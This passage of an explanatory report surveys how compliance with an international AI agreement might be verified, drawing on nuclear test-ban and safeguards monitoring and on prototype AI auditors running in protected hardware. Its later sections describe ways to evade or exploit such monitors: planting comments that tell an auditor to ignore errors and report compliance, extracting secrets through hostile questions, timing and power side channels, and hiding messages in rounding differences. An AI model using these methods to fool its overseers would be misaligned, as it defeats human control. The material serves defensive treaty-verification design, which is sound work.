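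Some people at the centre worried about the earthquake prior, since a cheating state might well test a bomb where earthquakes never happen. The prior makes little difference for a large explosion. North Korea's third test, in 2013, scored 821.5 on the program's scale for the strength of an event, and its location counted for only 12.7 points against it. The prior matters more for a faint explosion that only a few stations pick up, the kind a cheating state would prefer. Global Association had already detected every North Korean test, so the case for NET-VISA rests on detecting smaller events and saving analysts' time.

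How the program learns is relevant to the ban on self-modification. As first installed, NET-VISA updated most of its seismic statistics every week, using the analysts' corrected results from the last sixty days. This creates a feedback loop, because the program's suggestions influence the analysts' decisions, which are then used to retrain it. If analysts habitually dismissed faint events from one region, NET-VISA would learn to dismiss them too. In principle, a state could also let one of its stations deteriorate until the program stopped treating a lack of detections there as evidence.

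*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower schedule, in which the program learns from five to ten years of data and then keeps the same statistics for a year or longer. The stated reason is consistency rather than fear of tampering, but the change also brings NET-VISA much closer to a frozen monitor that states could test once and then rely on.

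Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA's results as a second list to catch events that Global Association missed. In 2025 Working Group B, the CTBTO's forum for verification questions, approved the version with long-term statistics as the analysts' new starting point, according to the CTBTO. That was sixteen years after the project began. According to *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023), NET-VISA formed some events that did not meet the centre's official definition, and its performance fell when the testers applied that definition. This may have been one cause of the delay. Some of those events may well have been real, but a treaty monitor has to use the definition that the parties agreed on, even where its own statistics would give a better answer.

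### Reviewing surveillance footage

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors cannot always be at every reactor, so it uses cameras to record what happens between visits, and in 2021 it maintained more than 1,300 of them. Almost nothing happens in most of the video, but for some facilities an inspector takes several days to review one month of it, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

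Much of the effort has gone into finding casks, the heavy containers in which plant operators move spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so an undeclared cask movement would be serious. The IAEA and two American laboratories labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras at five facilities and trained a neural network to find the casks. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reported a mean average precision of 92.9% on a set of 475 images. This score combines how many casks the network found with how often its finds were correct, so it doesn't mean the network missed 7% of them.

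Finding a cask in a still picture is easier than recognising that someone is moving it. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version for Canadian-designed CANDU reactors that detects the movement itself. In tests it was far more accurate than the motion detection inspectors usually use. It flags each event in the review software and can start a report for the inspector, who decides what the event means.

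The clearest figures on saved labour come from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, which is now introducing a similar tool at installations across the EU. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the number of events inspectors had to examine closely in six months from 700 to 11. The centre, which developed the tool, states that the tool still catches everything that matters.

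That second claim is much harder to establish. The developers tested the tool at length with inspectors, but presumably on ordinary fuel movements, because hardly anyone has footage of a real diversion. Someone diverting fuel would try to make the movement look ordinary or keep it out of view. If the tool missed a diversion, it would probably be among the 689 events that inspectors no longer examine closely. Random checks of the discarded events would help, but they would use up some of the time saved.

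*AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) describes another way to deal with the shortage of violations to train on. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, trained a program only on video of normal behaviour, so that it would flag anything unusual without anyone having to list the possible violations in advance. Sandia has since handed the program over to the IAEA.

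The IAEA keeps all of these tools in a supporting role. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, its summary of a January 2025 workshop, states that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The summary also favours small models built for one task over general-purpose ones, on the grounds that they are more reliable and easier to understand. The agency has installed a chatbot built on a large language model, but it works offline and helps with administration.

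### The pass or fail light

A treaty that limited the number of warheads, including those in storage, would need a way to confirm that an object in a container is a warhead. Its radiation would show this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of its plutonium or uranium. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and displays only the result. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) traces work on such devices to the late 1980s.

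The host must be sure that the device will not leak secrets, even when it malfunctions, and the inspector must be sure that the device's light depends on the measurement. Alexander Glaser explained in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it likes. *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) quotes a Russian weapons expert at an American demonstration in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

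It is hard to satisfy both sides with one device. The host worries that a device brought by the inspector contains a hidden transmitter or memory, while the inspector worries that one supplied by the host contains a hidden switch. The inspector might want to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then it has handled classified data and the host won't release it. Analysts in Vienna look at raw data every day, but here no one can do that to settle a disputed result.

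Builders therefore prefer simple parts, although most have not kept to them. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser used much simpler parts, building their prototype around an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, all of which hobbyists have mapped, while a modern chip has billions. A chip this small leaves little room for a hidden switch. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s sabotaged a home-computer chip to defeat a warhead inspection that did not yet exist.

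The prototype counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes, and sorts them by energy into twelve bins. It then compares the count in each bin, $M_i$, with the count from a reference object, $T_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}.$$

A low total means the objects match. Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources in place of warheads. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured the pair 150 times. The two sets of totals were clearly separate. The program is only about 4,000 bytes long, so experts from both sides could read all of it.

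Even with a perfect device, negotiators would have to agree on how large a difference still counts as a match, because warheads of the same type vary a little with age and manufacture. They would also need a reference warhead that both sides believe is genuine. An inspector might pick one at random from a deployed missile, but someone would then have to store its recorded signature and keep it secret.

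According to Kütt and Glaser, nobody in nearly thirty years of work had demonstrated a barrier that a host would allow near classified objects and an inspector would trust. In *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla also identifies the main problem as building an electronic barrier that the inspector can authenticate. Other researchers would avoid electronics in the critical steps. The talk *Hardware Security at the Limit* describes a method that uses physical processes to confirm that two objects match without recording the secret. But Areg Danagoulian of MIT, who works on a similar method, warned in I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* that a fake made of other materials could give off exactly the same radiation as a real warhead.

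An AI inspector that reads secret code and reports only a verdict would have to satisfy the same two parties, but it would consist of billions of weights instead of a readable 4,000-byte program.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

Nuclear monitoring has a good overall record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed test bans, American-Russian arms limits and agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. For each kind of agreement, the strongest monitoring system had no known major failure. But these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and any undetected violations would be missing from this record.

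The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. Better software for reviewing footage would not have helped, because the IAEA had no cameras at the secret sites. An AI monitor that reads the records of declared data centres would likewise miss undeclared ones.

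A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but it cannot change how fast seismic waves travel through the Earth. AI monitors mostly lack this advantage, because the operator of a data centre controls both the activity and much of the evidence. By choosing what software to run, the operator can shape even physical signals such as power consumption and heat. It could pause a forbidden training run, slow it down or mix it with permitted work. Forbidden and permitted work also consist largely of the same arithmetic, so even an accurate measurement of the chips may not distinguish them.

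The lack of test data for AI monitoring is just as much of a problem. Analysts in Vienna recorded 42,782 events in 2013. Nearly all were natural, but each one helped test the stations and software. States also carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996, so seismologists know what a test looks like. There are no confirmed violations of an AI agreement to learn from. Declared training runs could provide some test data, as earthquakes do for nuclear monitoring, since a monitor that cannot recognise a large declared run is unlikely to find a concealed one.

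Sandia's method of learning only what is normal would transfer less well to data centres. A spent fuel pond looks much the same for decades, whereas AI companies change their chips and training methods all the time, so a program that flagged everything unusual would mostly flag ordinary technical progress. A monitor trained on American data centres could also perform less well in China. An AI detector trained on thirty years of data from NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, performed less well outside the region it had learned from, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka, diğer yöntemlerin kaçırdığı deprem sinyallerini tespit edebiliyor* (2026).

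Staged violations look more promising. In November 2026 the CTBTO held an exercise in the Namibian desert with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. As Floyd described it to Kommersant, the organisers invented a nuclear test and planted evidence of it. One team then searched the area while others played the host government and the states that had asked for the inspection. Under an AI agreement, a laboratory could carry out an undeclared run with the organisers' knowledge to test whether the monitor detected it. This would test only the tricks that the organisers thought of. The Namibian exercise was only the third of its kind in the CTBTO's thirty years, according to Africanews. Tests under an AI agreement would have to happen more often, because AI hardware changes far too quickly for a test every decade.

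Baker is fairly optimistic about agreements that cover large training runs on specialised chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. For instance, states have already disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which are at least as sensitive as a list of data centres. He recommends starting with a limited monitoring system and strengthening it when politics allows, since the strongest nuclear monitoring systems all grew out of weaker ones.

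His other main recommendation is to develop secure ways of inspecting AI chips that protect their users' secrets. Builders of information barriers have been attempting something very similar for warheads since the late 1980s. Nuclear negotiators made progress without such tools because they mostly chose limits that inspectors could check with simple measurements, such as counts of deployed missiles. AI negotiators could do the same by capping hardware, as in Omohundro's scheme, although that would be a much cruder rule than a limit on training runs.

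## An AI inspector that reads secret code and reports only a verdict

An information barrier, such as the pass or fail light for warheads, turns a few physical measurements into an answer to one question. To learn what a data centre is training, an inspector would have to read source code, operators' commands and logs, which differ between companies and change constantly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests giving this work to an AI. It would examine the code and commands on site, then release either a report free of confidential material or a simple compliance verdict. Outsiders might learn only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models.

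Hendrycks and colleagues call these "AI-assisted inspections" and describe them as speculative but increasingly plausible. The idea is part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a theory of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner dominance through AI. A state can use this threat to demand inspections, which then help it avoid sabotaging data centres that only run consumer services. A wrong verdict might therefore lead one country to attack another's computers, whereas under a treaty it might cause a diplomatic crisis.

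### Why a person cannot do this as easily

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that human inspectors would pick up secrets by accident, or leak them. An engineer who reads a laboratory's training code can't forget a clever technique she finds there, however honest she is. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains why software might do better. Programmers can write code that remembers and transmits only what the job requires, and all parties can inspect it "down to the byte" beforehand, which gives them a guarantee they can't have about a person.

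This argument is weaker for a neural network than for an ordinary program. The parties can read the software that supplies the model with files and blocks any forbidden output. They can also confirm that the model has the agreed weights, but they cannot predict its verdicts from those weights. So they can have good reason to believe that the inspector will reveal only its verdict, but much less reason to believe that the verdict will be correct.

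AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that a deterrence scheme shouldn't rely on tools that don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Researchers have since built two prototypes of this general kind of tool, but neither has inspected a data centre.

### The Trusted Capable Model Environment

A team at Google and Google DeepMind had already outlined a more general concept. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME), in which a fixed model computes on secrets from several parties and releases only an agreed kind of answer. They introduce it with an old puzzle from cryptography. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a fortune. With a TCME, they would agree on:

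- a model, such as Google's openly available Gemma
- a prompt, telling the model to answer "first" if the first fortune is bigger and "second" otherwise
- input limits, so that each fortune is a 32-bit whole number
- output limits, so that only "first" or "second" can leave the system

In general, $n$ parties hold secrets $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and want to know

$$y = F(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

for some question $F$ that they have agreed on. The answer should be correct, and no party should learn anything else about the others' secrets. In a treaty inspection, $x_1$ could be a laboratory's code and $x_2$ the verifier's confidential list of warning signs.

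Shumailov and colleagues require the model to have three properties. It must be stateless, so that nothing it reads can leak out later or influence another case. The routes for information in and out must be explicit and fixed, and the parties must be able to verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in place. The model must also be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. In January 2025, the team considered all three only partly achievable.

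Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the ideal with an imaginary machine. Engineers build an open model directly into a chip, and the parties X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints. The parties can erase the machine's working memory, a metal enclosure blocks radio signals, and the only possible output is a number from one to ten. The closest existing technology is the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs agreed code and can prove to outsiders which code it runs. They thought this was already good enough for a practical version, but an awkward one, because Nvidia's leading AI chips were not guaranteed to keep nothing between uses and operators would have to cut the power to be sure.

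*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, which runs small open models on an Nvidia H100 chip in its protected mode. At start-up, the system takes about a minute to compute a hash of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. For each answer, it also signs hashes of the input and output, so the parties can later check which model produced which verdict from which files. The signatures add well under 1% to the running time.

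### Why not use cryptography instead

Cryptographers can already solve the millionaires' problem without trusting any model. In multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its input secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Both methods can be mathematically proven secure under stated assumptions. A TCME has only what Shumailov and colleagues call heuristic guarantees, which depend on how well its model and hardware work in practice.

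They concede that for small, well-defined problems, cryptography is probably safer and needs less computation. But the computation grows with the number of elementary logical steps in the calculation, and someone has to write those steps down. Nobody knows how to do this for a question such as "Is this code preparing to train a prohibited model?" Human language is too imprecise to translate fully into a mathematical function, so a TCME that answers such questions can never be completely proven correct.

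Running a whole language model under encryption is possible but extremely slow. Duddu and He cite one system that takes about five minutes to produce a single token, or word fragment, from a model with seven billion weights. If an inspector needed 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning would take about three and a half days. On protected hardware, models of similar size answered a whole question in two or three seconds. This difference in speed is the main practical case for a TCME, and it is a strong case if the parties trust the hardware.

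### The regulator's audit

Shumailov and colleagues also describe an audit that resembles a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data as promised, for instance by never storing passwords unencrypted. The company does not want to reveal its code. The two agree on a model and a prompt, and engineers fix both in the system. The model can read the company's code and database but cannot change them. It may answer only YES or NO, where YES means that the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. A YES alerts both the company and the regulator.

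The same arrangement could check training logs against a treaty's threshold, but the verdict would depend on how the question is worded. Whether a storage method would "endanger" a customer is a matter of opinion, and no one sees how the model settles it. Negotiators who could not agree on what counts as a prohibited training run might be tempted to put a vague phrase in the prompt and leave the model to interpret it. They would then learn what the phrase prohibited only when the model first reported a violation.

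### Illustration: what a year of verdicts can reveal

Suppose that a monitor gives one answer a day, choosing from $m$ possible answers. Each can reveal at most $\log_2 m$ bits, so $n$ answers reveal at most

$$I \le n \log_2 m.$$

With a daily yes or no, $m = 2$ and the limit is 365 bits a year. If the monitor can also stay silent, there are three possible outcomes and the limit rises to about 578 bits.

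One yes-or-no verdict a day can leak at most 365 bits a year. That is tiny compared with a laboratory's files, but it is enough to give the locations of eight secret sites to within ten metres, or to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. How much leaks depends on who chooses the questions. If the question never changes and the answer is "no violation" on 99% of days, each answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, or roughly 30 bits a year. A verifier who could ask about secrets one bit at a time, starting with "Is the first bit of the key a 1?", would get the full 365.

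*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) builds this limit into a prototype. An AI auditor reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error, and a simple filter blocks anything else. With four possible answers and a limit of 40 questions, a session can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too few to reveal a 256-bit key in one audit, but four audits of the same files could in principle extract all of it. A treaty would therefore need to limit the total number of questions over its lifetime as well as the number per visit.

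Letting the verifier choose the questions makes it harder for a state to prepare for them. If the question and the model never change, a cheating state can run its own copy of the inspector and keep disguising its code until the copy answers NO. Shumailov and colleagues note that an open model is easier to trust but also lets attackers search at leisure for inputs that deceive it. Harack makes a similar point about tests in general, since a prover who knows their content can prepare for them while defying their purpose. However, unpredictable questions also make it easier for the verifier to spy. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question before the auditor answers it, which would stop the crudest attempts at espionage. Alternatively, the parties could approve a few hundred questions together and draw some at random on the day of the inspection.

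### A report leaks more than a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues would allow the AI to write a short report instead of a verdict. Duddu and He's experiments suggest that this is much riskier than reporting only a verdict. They gave models passages of text in which names, places, dates and similar details counted as secret, then tried to extract the secrets with hostile questions. They made the test deliberately harsh by giving their attack program the secrets and having it adjust its questions to extract them. To defend against these attacks, they retrained the models to resist such questions, then added a second AI that checked each answer and rewrote any that revealed secret information. The table shows how often hostile questions made each model reveal a secret word for word.

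| Model | No defence | Retraining | Retraining and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 18% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57% | 16% | 1% |

The protected hardware worked as intended throughout. It kept outsiders from reading the model's memory, but it could not prevent the model from revealing the contents of that memory in its output to them.

The defences also had side effects. When questions asked Gemma to describe or spell out a secret, retraining alone raised the leak rate from 22% to 33%, and adding the checker reduced it to 5%. In a separate task, where the models compared several parties' private lists, the two defences together lowered Gemma's accuracy score from 0.78 to 0.64.

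The true leak rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because Duddu and He used an automatic tool to identify secrets, and any secret it missed did not count as a leak. This matters for AI laboratories because such a tool can detect a name or a telephone number, but a laboratory's most valuable secret may be an unusual way of ordering its training data, which looks like any other technical detail.

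A form with fixed fields seems a better compromise than free text. Identifying one workload out of 1,000 and one broken rule out of twenty takes a little over 14 bits. The verifier would know where to look next, and the model could not describe the code.

### How well models judge what they read

Shumailov and colleagues tested a model on a far simpler task than inspecting a laboratory. They generated 1,000 random graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, each with 5 to 25 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model released in 2024, was asked whether a proposed colouring with three colours was valid, meaning no two joined points had the same colour. It could answer only YES or NO and was not allowed to show any code. Its YES answers were right 83% of the time, but it correctly identified only 14% of the valid colourings, and its overall accuracy was 35%.

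These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid, so a program that always printed YES would have been right about twice as often as the model. They also imply that the model accepted roughly 8% of the invalid colourings and 14% of the valid ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because it said the colours ran from 1 to 3 and then gave an example that used 0, 1 and 2. A similar mistake in a treaty prompt could lead to repeated false accusations.

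The result is now mainly of historical interest. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model was better at writing a program to check a colouring than at checking one itself, and a current model would write the program and run it. A treaty monitor should be able to do the same whenever a question has an exact answer, such as whether the operations in a log total more than $10^{26}$.

Rowstron's 2026 test is much closer to a real inspection. He took 21 published computer science papers with public code and treated the code as secret. An AI agent acting for the verifier split five broad questions into many small ones. The auditor, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, searched the files and answered each small question. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

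Given the right paper, the system concluded that the code implemented it in 18 of the 21 cases. It found two partial matches and one failure. The failure verdict appears correct, because a later check found that the project's source files were empty shells. Rowstron then repeated the audits with a wrong paper chosen at random, and the system rejected all 21. It had also caught a subtle discrepancy in his own work, where an early draft of his paper described a limit on the number of questions that his code did not yet enforce. A treaty monitor would have to make much the same kind of comparison between a declaration and the code behind it.

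The system was less consistent when the questions called for opinion. Three of the five questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, yet 18 of 63 changed. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20%, but this is true only if the total includes the two questions about the paper. He found that most of the changed verdicts were close to borderline, which is where a state trying to get around a treaty would try to stay.

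As a further check, Rowstron gave a coding tool full access to the papers and code. It disagreed with 11 of the auditor's 105 answers, none of them about whether the code matched the paper. In one case the auditor had reported insecure home-made cryptography where the tool found only a standard library. In the project with empty files, the auditor had first found that the code did not implement the paper, but later judged it to be complete. The auditor carries nothing over from one question to the next, which protects secrets but also kept it from noticing the contradiction. The tool used the same Gemini model as the auditor, so the 11 disagreements would not include any mistake that both made.

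Another serious limitation for treaty use is that the prototype only simulated the protected hardware and ran the model on Google's own servers. China would be very unlikely to send its laboratories' code to Google, and the United States would not send its own to a Chinese company. The parties would need a model they could run themselves, which Rowstron thinks currently means a less capable one.

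### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A prover can also try to mislead the auditor by placing a comment in the code that tells it to ignore errors and report compliance. Rowstron thinks it is infeasible to keep such text from the auditor, which has to read the files, so he tries to make the attempt leave evidence. Before the audit starts, the prover must supply a hash of every file, so it cannot alter the files in response to the questions. The system then adds every file the auditor opens to a signed record of the session. The verifier can also ask directly whether the files contain instructions aimed at an AI.

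This might deter a company that fears being taken to court, but it is less convincing between states. If the trick works, the verdict is clean and nobody has a reason to examine the record. Rowstron also encrypts the detailed record so that only the prover can open it. A prover can open it to clear its name, but will keep it closed if guilty. A treaty could address this by making refusal to open the record a breach in itself.

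### Leaks through timing and power

An observer can measure more than the verdict. A model takes longer when it writes more before answering, and chips draw more power when they work harder. Security researchers call such leaks side channels. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture and settings from a chip's magnetic emissions or its memory traffic. If a verifier could distinguish sixteen response times, a yes or no and its timing would together carry up to five bits instead of one. The annual limit in the illustration would rise from 365 bits to 1,825.

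Timing is the easier leak to close. Duddu and He make their model produce the same number of tokens whatever the answer, then discard the padding. Rowstron suggests, but did not implement, holding back every answer until a fixed time has passed, perhaps twenty minutes. Forty questions would then take more than thirteen hours, which is slow but acceptable for a treaty inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that would remove timing and electrical side channels from a data centre's outside connections, along with messages hidden in network addressing information. The two sides would not need to trust the same processor.

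Electrical power is harder to deal with, mainly because the host controls the building. The host's meters might reveal something about the verifier's secrets, though they don't threaten the host's own. Harack gives the example of a test for dangerous biological knowledge, which may itself contain such knowledge. A host that could tell which files needed the most computation to inspect would also learn what to disguise next time.

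Duddu and He do not study attacks on the protected hardware itself and assume that its operators have set up suitable defences. That is a large assumption when the possible attackers include American and Chinese intelligence services. Harack thinks that today's protected chips are probably good enough for commercial models, but points out that industry did not design them to withstand great powers. For state secrets, he would prefer a heavily secured data centre that both sides oversee. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists further precautions, including isolation from outside networks, memory wiping and repeating the computation on several different kinds of machine.

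### Illustration: 1,000 workloads and 59 alarms

Suppose that a monitor examines 1,000 workloads, of which 1% violate the agreement. It detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted workloads. On average it raises 9.5 correct alarms from the ten violations and 49.5 false ones from the other 990 workloads. The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16.$$

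About five alarms in six are false, even though the monitor is right 95% of the time. To make half of the alarms real, its designers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to just under 1%.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Passing the 59 flagged workloads to another monitor with the same error rates would leave about nine real alarms and two or three false ones, so nearly four in five would be real. However, the share of violations missed would rise from one in twenty to almost one in ten. To make the errors independent, the second monitor should come from a different developer, ideally in a different country.

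By the same calculation, only about one in 2,000 cleared workloads would be a violation. That figure assumes the 95% detection rate measured on test cases, which may not hold for a real cheat, who will have tried to build something unlike them. If careful disguise cut the detection rate to 20%, the monitor would miss eight of the ten violations, while its results on test cases stayed the same.

Opinions differ on whether a missed violation or a false alarm is worse. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026), which sets out design goals for automatic compliance checks on AI systems, treats wrongly clearing a violator as an especially serious error. Between nuclear powers, a false alarm could be just as bad. AI Frontiers describes how American officials might mistake Chinese stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a dash to superintelligence, and respond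 with sabotage. A missed breakthrough could leave the United States permanently behind. The article is about intelligence gathering in general, but an AI inspector poses the same dilemma, because lowering its alarm threshold makes missed violations less likely and false alarms more likely.

### When a government disputes the verdict

A government accused of a violation will often deny it, whether or not it is guilty. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed check doesn't show what caused it. Somebody may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the evaluation software may have misjudged an unusual case. If a government that cheats can always blame a malfunction, the monitor deters much less.

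A bare verdict does little to settle the dispute. Marino and Lane reject a simple "non-compliant" label for their own purposes because whoever has to fix the problem needs to know at least which item broke which rule, though they accept that an outside inspector may not have enough access to provide this. The parties could rerun the disputed case on a fresh copy of the monitor, which would show that the verdict was genuine but not that it was correct.

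People will probably have to look at the evidence at some point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar monitor, a classifier that checks the inputs and outputs of an AI model in use and can report only "permitted" or "not permitted". Material it flags could go to a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection. This is sensible, but it brings back the human inspectors the AI was supposed to replace. In the illustration above, the committee would read the secrets of about 50 innocent workloads for every ten violations. A false alarm therefore exposes some of the prover's secrets as well as harming its reputation. A verifier more interested in spying than in compliance would have a reason to prefer an oversensitive monitor.

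In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks essay that proposed declaring large training runs, Daley (2026) describes how such problems make each other worse. States that fear espionage restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which revives the fear of espionage. He argues that even a perfect cryptographic protocol could not settle who should be trusted with ambiguous evidence.

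In Uppsala University's (2026) dataset of past treaties, 47.4% of multilateral treaties rely on inspectors from an institution, compared with 4.9% of bilateral ones. The accompanying analysis favours a neutral secretariat for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Under an agreement between only the United States and China, the two countries would more likely inspect each other, as the parties do in 95% of bilateral treaties. A review committee with equal numbers from each country could easily deadlock, so the agreement would also have to specify what happens when the committee cannot resolve an alarm.

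## Access to data centres: recording, sampling and rerunning AI workloads

An AI inspector that reads secret code can check only the files the prover gives it. A laboratory that had carried out a prohibited training run could hand over the code and logs of a permitted one, and even a faultless inspector would clear the laboratory. The file hashes in Rowstron's prototype stop the prover from changing its files during the audit, but they don't show that the files describe what the chips did.

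*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, proposes a way to close this gap. Its author, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, invites specialists to find mistakes in it. Nobody has yet built the whole system.

The draft assumes the worst about both sides. The prover is a government working with all its companies to hide a violation, and the verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the prover's models. Both have first-rate hackers. But neither wants to be caught, which makes the task a good deal easier. An open enemy can attack as often as it likes, while a state that pretends to comply has to succeed every time. Cankaya therefore tries to make the risk of discovery outweigh the gain from cheating, rather than to make cheating impossible. (A state could still practise on a copy of the equipment, so its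 first real attempt might be a good one.)

His sample rules include a list of approved models and a list of prohibited uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Counting a data centre's total operations gives little evidence of compliance with either, so he wants evidence of every forward pass (each run of data through a neural network).

### Recording traffic without reading it

The system divides a data centre's AI chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred, called pods, and allows each pod only one link to the outside, which is monitored. A network tap on that link copies everything that passes, including users' questions, the model's answers, file transfers and operators' commands. Taps are ordinary equipment; Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 of them to record trading traffic in Frankfurt.

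Cankaya's tap cuts the traffic into batches and computes a hash of each one, without interpreting it. The hash is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the record without revealing it. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps either the traffic itself or whatever it needs to regenerate the traffic exactly.

The tap belongs to the verifier but sits in the prover's building, so the prover has to be sure that it sends out nothing except hashes. An optical splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of the tap's whole output. The prover computes hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match the tap's. Its equipment then converts the signal from light to electricity and back, and sends it on in batches or at random moments, which destroys any message hidden in the light or the timing. The verifier has no reason to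 trust that equipment, so a second splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the verifier's device for comparison. The tap doesn't timestamp the hashes, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Both parties record when the hashes arrive instead.

With this arrangement, neither side has to trust the other's chips. They only have to agree on simple optical parts, which both can examine under a microscope. This is an advantage over information barriers for warheads, which depend on electronics that both sides accept.

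A hash does not show what kind of data it was computed from, so the prover also writes a manifest, which might list one series of hashes as an answer to a user and the next as a file download. These descriptions are still unverified at this stage.

### Rerunning a random sample

The hashes become useful when the verifier tests some of them. A test has six steps:

1. The verifier chooses hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way optical link into a sealed environment inside the prover's data centre.
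2. The prover supplies the original traffic for those hashes, the matching part of the manifest, and the weights and settings needed to repeat the work.
3. At least three small computer clusters, with no connection to outside networks, check that the traffic produces the recorded hashes. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another, and a third party the third.
4. Each cluster reruns the calculation and compares the result with the record.
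5. Each screens the workload against the agreement's rules.
6. If the clusters agree, a result in the agreed format leaves over a link that both sides can watch.

The underlying text, code and weights stay in the room. If the sample is clean, the result may list only the hashes that passed. If there is a violation, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The prover fails the test outright if it cannot produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match its hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the settings, or something may have broken. If the three clusters disagree, no result is released and an investigation begins. A dishonest verifier could exploit this rule by making its own cluster disagree on purpose, since each blocked result would leak one bit of information about the prover's secrets. The parties would therefore need to agree on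 how many such disagreements to tolerate.

Rerunning an AI workload exactly is difficult because chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A neural network performs billions of such additions. A verifier that insisted on exact matches would keep rejecting honest provers, but if it accepted approximate matches, a prover could hide messages in the small differences.

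Cankaya's remedy is to record everything that affects the order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment when a model is answering users, and it is a single number. He has used this method to reproduce a small model, Qwen3 4B, exactly. His program is a proof of concept, and he hasn't yet made it fast.

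The verifier may also have no trustworthy computer powerful enough to rerun a large model. In that case, a small trusted computer can give the inputs to a fast, untrusted machine but withhold the prover's recorded answer. The fast machine can't fake a match with an answer it has never seen, so it has to do the calculation.

### Where an AI model comes in

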